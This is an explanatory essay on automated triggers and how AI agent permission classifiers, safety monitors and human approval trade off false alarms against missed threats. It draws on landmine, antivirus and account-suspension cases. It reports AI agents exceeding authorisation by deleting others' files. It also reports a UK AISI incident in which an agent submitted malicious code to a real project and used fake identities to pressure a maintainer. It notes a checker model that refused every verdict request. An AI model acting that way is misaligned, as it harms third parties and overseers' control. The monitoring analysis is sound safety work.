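Anthropic kept C fairly low by sending blocked questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier, and in its tests blocks on biology questions fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches dangerous requests. If so, a better classifier could have avoided most of the earlier blocks with little loss of protection. Anthropic says building one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, which is a reasonable defence as long as somebody later narrows the trigger. Anthropic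 reports fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but it chose a wider safety margin for computer security because the new model was better at hacking.

### Error rates published for deployed classifiers

AI developers now publish some of the numbers needed for these formulas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives false positive rates on chemistry questions for the predecessor of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The main outside test of agent-action classifiers is *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded which of the agents' actions each product's own checker approved.

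| Classifier | Tested by | Harmless events blocked | Threats missed | What they tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 0.4% | 17% | 10,000 real staff commands; 52 real dangerous ones |
| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues | 37% | 54% | 76 actions in simulated tasks |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues | 10% | 93% | 200 actions in simulated tasks |
| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues | 31% | 80% | 84 actions in simulated tasks |
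| Weapons-misuse classifier, 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues | At most about 0.05% | No comparable rate | A month of real user queries |
| Weapons-misuse classifier, 2025 | *Constitutional Classifiers* | 1.5% or 26% | No comparable rate | Two sets of chemistry questions |

The two results for Claude Code differ so much mainly because the tests measured different things. Anthropic's sample of harmless commands came from its employees' everyday work. Yang and colleagues used tasks in which the agent had to delete, restart or cancel something, and about 40% of the actions they recorded went beyond what the task permitted.

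They also judged the actions by rules that the checkers mostly could not see. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The agent also deletes a colleague's files, and the checker approves. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit. Of the 143 actions that broke a rule, 132 broke one that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

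It seems fairer to criticise Claude Code's classifier for allowing these actions than to criticise a checker that was never given a rule against them. Anthropic says it instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. A classifier that followed this instruction strictly would have stopped many of these actions.

None of the three checkers was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. Codex's checker blocked 7% of forbidden actions and 10% of permitted ones. On these tasks, a block gave little indication of whether an action was forbidden, just as a pressure mine's explosion gives little indication of whether a soldier or a civilian stepped on it. However, the samples were so small that a modest difference could have gone undetected.

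The checkers did much better when Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying whose files and which systems the agent could touch. They missed between 8% and 26% of the forbidden actions and wrongly blocked only 2% or 3% of the permitted ones. But in 384 reruns with the rules included, the agents attempted no forbidden actions, so the checkers had little left to catch.

Using a stronger model as the checker was much less successful. With Claude Opus 5.5 in that role, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But Opus had refused every request for a considered verdict, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The miss rate alone didn't show that wrongful blocks had risen from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

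Cunningham and colleagues ran the weapons-misuse classifier on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attempts at misuse, so harmless flagged queries made up at most 0.05% of all traffic. They compare this with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. But their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably comes from differences in traffic or measurement rather than the new design. They did not publish a miss rate. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours, which is good evidence that the classifier is hard to beat, but a miss rate can't be calculated from it.

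### Why test results may not hold in use

A trigger's false positive rate depends on who is using the system. The 2025 misuse classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26% of those in a much harder one, so it would have wrongly flagged a research chemist's questions far more often than a chemistry student's. An average across all users hides this difference. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Yet *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the online school DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model, partly because the safeguards refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

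Axelsson had noticed a related weakness in the largest intrusion-detection trial of his day, which the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored. When the organisers introduced new attacks for the final test, detection rates fell sharply but false alarm rates stayed about the same. He suspected that false alarm rates held steady because the organisers had not varied the harmless traffic, so the detectors were never tested on anything both new and harmless. He also expected attackers to study any detector on the market and change their methods to avoid it, which would lower its detection rate after release.

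Anthropic's 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's later figure of 7% comes from attacks that Apollo Research invented, and the company warns against taking it as the rate on real traffic.

Records from real use can be just as hard to interpret. About 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto have included at least one block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow anyone down. But a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same figure in sessions of about 26 checked actions, even if none of those actions was dangerous. Somebody would have to review a sample of the blocks to tell how many were correct.

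A company can do that for its own tripwire during an alarm-only trial. If people examine a random 200 of the firings, the company can estimate precision without knowing the base rate. Missed threats are harder to find. In the fleet example, only about one in a million of the actions that the tripwire lets through is dangerous, so a random sample would almost certainly contain none. The company has to plant harmless imitations of threats and count how many the trigger catches, and the result depends heavily on how obvious the imitations are. Claude Code's classifier stopped 89% of the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment but only 46% of the forbidden actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, most of which looked like ordinary maintenance.

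## Deciding whether a person must approve the response

Once a designer knows roughly how often a trigger will be wrong, they must decide whether to require a person to approve each response. The US Army has faced this choice with the Claymore, a directional mine that throws 700 steel balls across a 60-degree arc. Soldiers in Vietnam commonly rigged it to tripwires, according to the National Research Council's *Alternatives Available Today*, but by 2001 Army doctrine called for a soldier to fire it by hand through an electric wire.

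The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains the Pentagon's terms for a person's control over a weapon. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets that the person has selected, and "on the loop" if the person can watch the weapon and halt it. With the person "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has activated it. A Claymore mine has a person in the loop when someone fires it by wire, but not when a tripwire sets it off.

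### Spider and its disputed switch

When President Clinton declined to sign the Mine Ban Treaty, he said the United States would consider joining once it had fielded alternatives to anti-personnel mines. The Army's main alternative was Spider. In a Spider field, an operator at a remote station runs up to 63 control units, each with six small grenade launchers, according to *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, a report by the Pentagon office that oversees weapons tests (DOT&E). The units spread tripwires over the ground, but touching one only alerts the operator, who then decides whether to fire.

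The original design also had a software feature called the battlefield override switch. With the switch on, anyone who touched a tripwire would set off the grenades directly, as with an ordinary mine. Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* quotes the Pentagon as saying that the heads of the armed services believed Spider without the switch would be "insufficient to meet tactical operational conditions and electronic countermeasures". Their concern was that an enemy could make the whole field useless by jamming the radio link.

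The Pentagon assured Congress that the operator could take back control at any time. But the operator could not do this if the enemy was jamming the link, which was the situation that was supposed to justify the switch.

The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), written by a committee of outside experts, agreed that the switch would give commanders more flexibility. It also concluded that even without the switch, the weapon would have significant advantages over the Army's old mines and would put fewer civilians and friendly troops at risk. It recommended writing two versions of the software and letting the president choose between them.

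Scott Stedjan of the United States Campaign to Ban Landmines called Spider "another conventional landmine with a switch" (The American Prospect, 2006). At the end of 2005, Congress told the Army to study the possible indiscriminate effects of its new mine technologies before deciding whether to produce them. Human Rights Watch (2006) attributes that demand to the switch.

In 2007 Spider still had an automatic mode, for use "if authorized". According to DOT&E, the Army had removed it by 2008, citing congressional interest and budget decisions. The Pentagon also changed the number of casualties Spider was required to inflict, to match what an operator could achieve. Planners evidently expected Spider to hit fewer enemies if a person made every decision.

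### What the operator cost

A buried mine needs no operator or observation post to go off. In 2009 DOT&E judged that Spider's loss of automatic firing, together with the system's complexity, had reduced a unit's ability to control and fight a Spider field. A year later soldiers succeeded in 15 of 16 test missions, but DOT&E found that the results depended on training, clear rules on when to fire, and good communication between the operator and an observer.

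The control units were unreliable at first. A platoon running 20 of them for 60 hours could use up 86 disposable batteries, at a cost of $2,400. The units were also supposed to disable themselves if an enemy tampered with them, but in the 2010 test 22 of 43 new units did so without any tampering. That is a very high false trigger rate, though the response was mild because the unit only stopped working.

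The Army fixed the main faults, and in 2013 DOT&E rated Spider effective and suitable for use in the field. But in 2018 an upgraded version contributed to the unit's response in only 60% of enemy intrusions, and its control station completed 59% of missions without an essential failure, against a requirement of 91%. DOT&E reported that leaders did not trust the upgraded version.

Not all of these problems came from the human decision, since an automatic Spider would also have needed batteries and working software. Requiring an operator made the weapon depend on the radio link and on somebody being awake and watching. The National Research Council's committee warned that enemy fire, fatigue, weather and darkness can slow a soldier's reactions dramatically, and it thought no alternative could fully match the instant response of a mine. It based this on its members' judgement because it had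 no time to run simulations. The Army still accepted a slower weapon and kept it in service for years.

### Counting the harm done while a person decides

The benefit of automating a response is only the harm it prevents before a person could have acted. Suppose an intruder would do $1 million of damage over a week, but an analyst would have stopped him ten minutes after the alarm. Automating the response prevents only ten minutes of damage, or about $1,000 if the damage occurs at a steady rate.

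In the fleet of 2,000 AI agents, the tripwire makes 9 correct halts and about 1,000 wrong ones a day. Suppose a wrong halt costs $50, a person would answer each alarm in ten minutes, and a real threat does steady harm until somebody stops it. Halting automatically then costs about $50,000 a day in wrong halts and prevents ten minutes of harm from each of the nine threats, or 90 minutes in total. The company gains only if a threat does more than about $560 of harm a minute ($50,000 / 90).

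Let r be the harm a threat does per minute, t the delay in minutes, C the cost of a false trigger and p the trigger's precision. Removing the person is worthwhile when:

r > C × (1 − p) / (p × t)

This is the earlier firing rule, except that it counts only the harm averted during the delay. It assumes that reviewers cost nothing and make no mistakes. If reviewing takes five minutes an alarm and costs $60 an hour, skipping review also saves the company about $5,000 a day, which lowers the break-even point to about $500 a minute. Reviewers' mistakes lower it further.

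Harm often doesn't build up at a steady rate. An agent can delete a database in a second. In that case, the figure to use is the total harm done before the person answers, which has to exceed about $5,600 per threat in this example. The delay also has to be judged by when the harm becomes irreversible, which may be long before anyone is hurt. A user might wait a year to use instructions for making a pathogen, but nobody can take the instructions back ten minutes after the user gets them.

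Network floods clearly justify responding without a person's approval, since most end before a person could answer. A slow leak of unimportant files doesn't justify skipping approval, even if it looks alarming on a dashboard.

Precision changes the answer more than speed does. If the company added the second, independent check described earlier, it would have about 8 correct halts and 1 wrong one a day, and the break-even point would fall from $560 to about 63 cents a minute. Reviewing all nine alarms would take only 45 minutes a day, so a person could easily approve every halt, but the company would have much less reason to require it.

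### How approval becomes empty

With the original tripwire, the company has to review 1,009 alarms a day. At five minutes each, that takes 84 hours, which would fill more than ten eight-hour shifts without breaks. With three reviewers on duty at all times, the company could clear 864 alarms a day, and the backlog would grow by 145 every day. A single reviewer working one eight-hour shift would have less than half a minute for each alarm.

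He would probably get through them by clicking, like Anthropic's paid testers, who refused a plainly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

People also often miss rare threats even when they are trying to find them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. About 0.9% of the fleet's alarms are real, so if its reviewers did no better, they would miss nearly three of the nine real threats every day. Reading an agent's commands is a different task from searching a picture, so the reviewers' actual miss rate could be higher or lower.

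Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for a study published in 2015. They found that the nurses responded more slowly to a patient's alarm if they had recently been exposed to many alarms that needed no action. This behavior, called alarm fatigue, is fairly reasonable, because a nurse who ran to every alarm would neglect patients who needed her.

People also defer to machines when they have time to check. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students monitor the instruments of a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed about 3%. When the aid recommended something that the instruments plainly contradicted, most students did it anyway. The subjects were students rather than pilots, but the result is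 worrying for any system that shows reviewers its verdict before the evidence.

People are more likely to defer to software when they have little time to decide. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. A person approved the launch, but the approval added almost nothing to the software's conclusion. The British inquiry found that the soldiers' training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. It also thought that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

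Human approval is useful only if the approver can see enough to judge. The Army adapted Spider's technology into Matrix, which let a soldier with a laptop fire Claymores by radio from a distance. Human Rights Watch asked how that soldier could positively identify anyone. The Army's programme manager answered that Matrix used infrared and other sensors and that soldiers would identify targets by sight, but the Pentagon had not disclosed the distance. A security analyst who sees only "risk score 94" has a similar problem. To decide whether to approve the response, the analyst needs to see the command itself, what the user asked for and what the command would change.

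A company can test whether its reviewers really check what they approve. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons into real scans and record whether the screener notices. The company could plant harmless imitations of threats in the review queue and count how many the reviewers refuse. If they refuse only 14%, human approval isn't a useful check and the company should stop relying on it.

### Approval, veto or a temporary hold

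Designers have more options than requiring a person's approval or doing without it. These options differ most in what happens when nobody answers a request for approval, which is quite likely when something goes wrong at night.

| Arrangement | What happens at once | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An alarm goes to a reviewer | The response never takes place |
| Veto within a time limit | A countdown starts | The full response takes place |
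| Holding action, then review | The system pauses or restricts the suspect | The pause continues, or ends at a set time |

Requiring a person's approval makes sense when the response is severe and hard to undo, such as deleting a customer's account, and the threat is slow enough to leave time for review. A fast attack succeeds if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

A veto can combine the faults of the other two options. The threat keeps doing harm during a ten-minute countdown, and a wrong halt still goes ahead at the end unless someone has stopped it. A veto doesn't reduce the workload either. In the fleet, reviewers would have to examine 1,009 alarms to find the 1,000 that deserve a veto. If they managed only 864, the other 145 halts would go ahead, nearly all of them wrong. A veto works better when alarms are few and usually right, and when somebody is certain to be on duty. Someone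 overseeing a warship's missile defences meets those conditions more often than an office security team does overnight.

The holding action is usually the best of the three for software, because software can often pause without losing anything. The system might suspend an agent with its work saved, or stop a laptop from sending data out while leaving it running. Suppose a ten-minute pause costs the company $2, instead of the $50 for a full halt. The threat then has to do only about $22 of harm a minute to justify acting before a person looks. The reviewers still have 84 hours of work a day, so the company has to employ enough of them to keep up. If they fall behind, the pauses get longer and the cost of each one rises towards $50 or beyond.

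The National Research Council's committee saw a use for the same split on the battlefield. It favoured a device that sounds a warning and then fires rubber balls when somebody touches a tripwire. It noted that such non-lethal weapons could fire automatically and still comply with the Mine Ban Treaty, which would reduce the operator's work. Soldiers could keep lethal weapons for targets that a person had identified. Rubber balls can also injure people, so designers should still consider who will trip even the mild response.

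Some actions cannot safely be paused in this way. A power station may have no harmless paused state, and pausing a trading program may leave its owner with a half-completed transaction. In such cases, the designer has to assess the harm from a pause as carefully as the harm from a full stop.

### What government agencies advised in 2026

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest sorting actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone could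 reverse them.

They accept automatic restraint more readily. Their recommendations include rules that cut an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly, and default settings that make an agent stop and call a person when it is unsure. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it.

This asymmetry is mostly sound, because a stopped agent can usually be restarted, whereas deleted records may be gone for good. But stopping an agent can also be a high-impact action. If an agent manages the queue in a hospital's emergency department, an automatic stop deserves the same scrutiny as a deletion.

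The agencies also observe that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Whether their advice works depends on how many approvals an organisation's staff can handle, which they leave each organisation to find out. Their broader recommendation to use agents only for low-risk tasks would keep the number of approvals manageable, but companies already use agents for much more than that.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the joint authors, issued further interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, recommends human oversight of higher-risk activity, real-time monitoring and a named person responsible for each agent's operation. Organisations should also be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by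 cutting its access to the network and to the model that runs it. The NCSC warns them not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. Formal guidance will follow.

Naming a responsible person is a small requirement that fixes a common problem. An alarm sent to a shared mailbox at a weekend may go unread until Monday, turning a planned ten-minute delay into two days.

### Decisions needed faster than people can make them

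*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper in the Balsillie Papers series, starts from cases where a system can operate safely only by acting before any person could judge or authorise the action. It says a "governance latency gap" opens in these cases. Its example is an electricity grid that may have to isolate a hacked substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading.

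They propose moving the human decision to the design stage. The grid's operator writes down an "autonomy envelope", which lists what the defence may do without approval, such as isolating part of a network or limiting traffic. It also lists what the defence may never touch, such as the relays that protect the grid's equipment. Each automatic action expires after a set time unless a person renews it.

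Under a second rule, the defence must call a person if an action has run past its time limit, the system's confidence is too low, the estimated risk is too high, or the effects on outside systems are too large. Until someone answers, the defence switches to a mode with fewer powers.

This is a good structure for a holding action, and the renewal rule prevents a temporary block from becoming permanent because everyone forgot about it. The structure's weakness is that the call for help is itself a trigger, which any one of the four conditions can set off. If 5% of harmless events met each condition, independently of the others, the system would call a person for 19% of harmless events. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose measuring how often the system calls people needlessly and how often it fails to call them when it should. Their paper has no such measurements yet, and they describe their grid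 scenario as stylised.

Before concluding that no person can respond in time, a designer should check whether an earlier alarm would leave more time. Relays have long cut off electrical faults within milliseconds without human approval, because a short circuit spreads that fast. Intruders are often much slower. The hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for months before they opened the circuit breakers. If an alarm had gone off in the first week, an engineer could have taken a day to decide how to respond.

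### An alarm followed by a human shutdown

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to make such a decision on 28 July 2026. It was running AI agents on a hacking exercise and had deliberately given them internet access. That morning, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all related tests, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

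The staff did what people must do when a tripwire only raises an alarm. They looked at the evidence, saw that the problem was serious and stopped everything, not just the machine that had raised the alarm. That was sensible, because the later investigation found unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Stopping everything also caused fairly little disruption, since these were tests and no customers depended on them.

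But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, so most of the delay came before anyone knew they had to decide on a response. If the same alarm had stopped the agents automatically, it would have saved an hour at most. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic only afterwards, and it is now adding monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions during a test.

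AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, partly because a human maintainer had to approve any new code for the open-source project. The agent created fake identities to press for approval, but the maintainer still refused. Unlike the reviewer of 1,009 alarms, he had a single request to judge, the code in front of him and as much time as he liked. Even so, AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

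## Limiting automatic blocking inside an organisation's own systems

A pause is one of several responses an organisation can automate on its own computers and accounts. The table ranks seven of them, roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | Time to undo | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Nothing to undo | People whose activity is on record |
| Slow it down | Seconds or minutes | Anyone sharing the connection |
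| Ask for proof of identity | As long as the check takes, or days if the user has lost their phone | Programs that log in by themselves and cannot answer |
| Route to a less capable model | Seconds, if the user knows about it | Whoever relies on the answer |
| Isolate a machine | Minutes, if the machine still works | Everyone who uses its services |
| Revoke access | Minutes for the account, often hours for whatever stopped with it | Colleagues and customers |
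| Delete | Hours or days from a copy, never without one | Everyone who needs the data |

A sensible rule is to take only mild, reversible steps when the evidence is weak. For example, suppose an intruder would do $1,000 of damage. Slowing the connection would prevent $600 of that damage and cost a harmless user $1. Isolating the laptop would prevent all of it but cost a harmless user $100.

By the earlier firing rule, slowing the connection is worthwhile once the probability p of a real intruder passes about 0.2%. Isolation costs $99 more if there is no intruder and prevents $400 more damage if there is one, so it is the better choice only when p × 400 > (1 − p) × 99, which means p must be above about 20%. Between 0.2% and 20%, the company should slow the connection and look for more evidence.

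Strong evidence doesn't justify a severe response when a milder one would be enough. Quarantining a suspected virus stops it as effectively as deleting it, and keeps a copy in case the antivirus program was wrong.

### Sending a request to a weaker model

AI companies can respond mildly by switching to a weaker model, an option older security systems lacked. Claude Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and at the launch in June 2026 Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. OpenAI was already doing something similar. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, sends suspicious security work to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills.

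When a classifier flags a conversation with Fable, the conversation moves to a weaker model and stays there until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a notice appears and the user can quickly select Fable again. The flagged message may set off the classifier again unless the user edits it. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a user can lose the stronger model because of text that somebody else wrote.

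Switching to a weaker model is a milder response for some users than for others. A student asking how a virus enters a cell will probably get a good answer from either model. A virologist loses much more, because even after the August 2026 update Anthropic sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards. OpenAI offers a similar route for security work, where flagged users can regain the stronger model by verifying their identity, according to a post in the developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Combining rerouting with verification makes sense, because an honest professional goes through one identity check instead of getting worse answers every day.

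Anthropic originally hid one use of the fallback, in which Fable 5 would give researchers building their own AI a less capable model (Fortune, 2026). Critics objected, and the day after the launch Anthropic announced that it would make these switches visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

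A hidden downgrade is a more severe response than a visible one, even though the weaker model gives the same answer in both cases. A user who doesn't know they were switched to a weaker model can't reverse the switch or report a mistake, and may blame their own question for the poor answer. The company also loses the complaints that would help it find false triggers. There is still some case for secrecy, because an attacker can learn from each notice which wording failed.

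### McAfee's update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee posted new virus signatures for its business customers. One of them matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows uses to run many background services, including networking. McAfee's software mistook the file for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a and blocked or quarantined it. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reports that machines running one common version of Windows XP then restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection.

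McAfee first said that the fault had affected less than 0.5 per cent of its business customers. It later changed this to a "small percentage", according to Slashdot's *McAfee Retracts Lowball Bug Damage Estimate*. Outside guesses went as high as 300,000 computers. The University of Michigan's health system and medical school lost about 8,000 of their 25,000 machines before staff stopped the update remotely (Reed, 2010, *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*). About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients without serious injuries, according to Deccan Herald.

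McAfee posted a corrected update the same day and estimated late the next day that most of the affected systems were working again (*McAfee* (2010), an AFP report). The repair was slow because most of it had to be done by hand. Many companies distributed signatures from a central McAfee console, which spread the bad update faster but could not reach the broken machines to undo it. BetaNews' *One very false positive* adds that McAfee told customers to carry its repair tool to the machines on portable media, usually a USB drive, but the missing file could also stop USB drives from working. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites an estimate of 30 minutes' work per computer. At that rate, repairing Michigan's 8,000 machines would have taken 4,000 hours.

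McAfee's software followed the rule about weak evidence only nominally. A signature match is usually strong evidence, but this signature was at most a few hours old, and testing had missed its flaw after McAfee changed its quality checks. A match with an unproven signature is much weaker evidence than a match with one that has run on millions of machines for a month. Quarantine is reversible, but it was easy to reverse only on a computer that still worked. Anyone placing a response on the ladder should therefore consider how long recovery takes if it hits the wrong target.

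A small trial would have contained the damage. At least 32% of Michigan's computers were vulnerable, so if the university had first sent the update to ten randomly chosen machines, there would have been about a 98% chance of at least one failing. One of Bruneau's readers commented that their organisation already tested new signatures on an evaluation group first.

### Defender's deleted shortcuts

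Microsoft Defender had a comparable failure on 13 January 2023. One of its optional rules stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. After a faulty update, the rule began to match shortcuts, the icons that people click to open programs, and Defender deleted them. In *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, Woodgate (2023) does not say how many computers lost shortcuts.

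Microsoft withdrew the change within hours, according to Neowin's *Microsoft reminds all it's Friday the 13th as Defender deletes shortcuts* (2023). But the corrected update could not restore what Defender had already deleted. Microsoft wrote a script that recreated shortcuts for many, but not all, of the affected programs, and revised it several times. A week later AppRiver (2023), which resells Microsoft's services, still listed the problem as under repair.

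The programs themselves were unharmed, so this was much less serious than McAfee's error. It is still a good example of an excessive response, because customers had switched on a rule to block an action and it deleted files.

Defender made another false detection in 2026, but the damage was easier to repair. An update on 30 April caused it to flag root certificates from the company DigiCert, which Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust, and remove them from the computer's list of trusted certificates (TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Microsoft had rushed to catch malware signed with stolen certificates and made its detection too broad. This time Defender had quarantined what it removed, so the corrected update could restore it automatically. Some administrators who restricted updates had to check by hand.

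### Accounts suspended by mistake

Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, ran part of its business on Google's cloud. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's account, along with many others. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), monitoring detected the first failures at 22:10 UTC, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

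By the usual measure, Google reversed the suspension in about 20 minutes. But Railway's computers at Google had stopped and its disks there were unavailable. Railway also ran customers' software on its own machines and on Amazon's cloud. Those kept working at first, but the directions for reaching them came from a system at Google. When the stored copies of those directions expired, all of Railway's customers went offline. Most of the recovery took about eight hours.

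During the recovery, the code-hosting service GitHub began limiting an unusual burst of requests from Railway. This temporarily stopped some users from logging in and blocked new builds of their software. Slowing traffic is normally a mild response, but here it affected a company that was trying to repair an outage.

Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it, so it is impossible to say how good the trigger was. A limit on the response would have helped regardless. Google could have capped how many established accounts one automated action may suspend, or had someone phone the customer before switching off running machines. Railway accepted responsibility for depending so heavily on one supplier and is removing that dependency.

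A year earlier, Microsoft had locked legitimate users out of their work accounts at many organisations. Its new tool for revoking leaked passwords and log-in tokens acted on false alerts, which Microsoft traced to an internal logging error (Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*). According to the audit log in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), the tool arrived at 05:00:42 on a Saturday and first acted against the writer's account at 05:01, so nobody at the organisation could have tested it first. Asking users for a second proof of identity would have dealt with most stolen passwords and let the rightful owners keep working.

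Individual users can find it much harder to recover an account than a company with an account manager does. BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that tens of thousands of people complained in 2025 that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, often over supposed child sexual exploitation. One man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his support groups for 12 days. A former teacher waited more than two months. Users blame Meta's AI. Meta hasn't commented on that accusation, but denies a wider problem. It isn't clear that software alone was at fault, because the BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed and upheld the teacher's ban before Meta apologised.

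### How the CrowdStrike outage differs

A faulty detection update from a security company also caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. People often group the outage with these cases, but it came from a memory error, not from software mistaking a harmless file for a threat and acting on it. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update called for 21 inputs, but the software already on the computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read a 21st from beyond the end of the list, Windows crashed.

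An alarm-only trial prevents a rule from deleting the wrong file, but it would not have prevented these machines from crashing, because simply running the new detection caused the failure. Sending the update to a small group first would have limited the damage in either case.

### Arming a trigger in stages

The first safeguard is an alarm-only trial, which Microsoft calls audit mode. Microsoft advises customers to test Defender's rules this way and to add exclusions for false positives. In January 2023, customers who had the shortcut-deleting rule in audit mode lost nothing, and administrators elsewhere switched to that mode to stop the damage. But a trial covers only the version tested. Many of the customers who lost shortcuts had presumably used the rule for months before an update changed what it matched, so every update needs at least a short trial.

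Next, the organisation can turn on automatic blocking on a small share of its machines. If a fault affects 5% of computers, a random group of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected machine. For a fault that affects 0.5%, the group needs about 600 machines for the same chance. The group should include old machines and unusual departments, since a trial on the IT team's new laptops would have missed McAfee's Windows XP problem. The organisation also has to treat a lack of reports from a machine as a warning sign, because a computer stuck restarting can't send any.

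Staging an update leaves most machines without the newest protection for a while. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, a bad update costs $330 for each one it breaks, and one update in 2,000 is bad. Trying each update on 1% of the machines first then saves about $1,600 per update on average. An hour's delay is worth it unless the extra infections would cost more than that. For most signatures they won't, because the virus is unlikely to reach that company within the hour, but during a fast outbreak they might. The company could then send the new signature everywhere at once with a mild response, such as blocking a file from running, and stage only the quarantine. Even blocking would have crippled a computer in McAfee's case, so essential Windows files would need an exception.

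A cap on the number of targets a tripwire can halt per hour limits the damage from faults that a trial misses. In the fleet of 2,000 AI agents, the tripwire halts about 42 an hour on an ordinary day. A cap of 100 would leave room for busy periods, and if a bad rule started matching everything, 1,900 agents would keep running while somebody investigated. Microsoft has long used a similar cap in the software that copies a company's user accounts to Microsoft's cloud. By default, the software holds back any batch of more than 500 deletions until an administrator confirms them.

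Caps also make people look at sudden changes. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and nearly eight times as many in the following six months. More abuse, a broader rule or a faulty rule could explain the increase, but the published totals do not show which did.

An attacker could use up the cap by deliberately setting off 100 harmless halts, then attack the other agents freely until the hour was over. So at the cap, the tripwire should switch to a milder response, such as slowing the remaining agents down, instead of doing nothing. A fast-spreading worm is a harder problem because it sets off thousands of alarms at once, much as a bad update does. Timing often helps to tell them apart. If a rule changed ten minutes ago and is now firing on a file that has been on every machine for years, the rule is probably wrong. The cap could therefore be strict for the first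 day after each rule change and looser afterwards.

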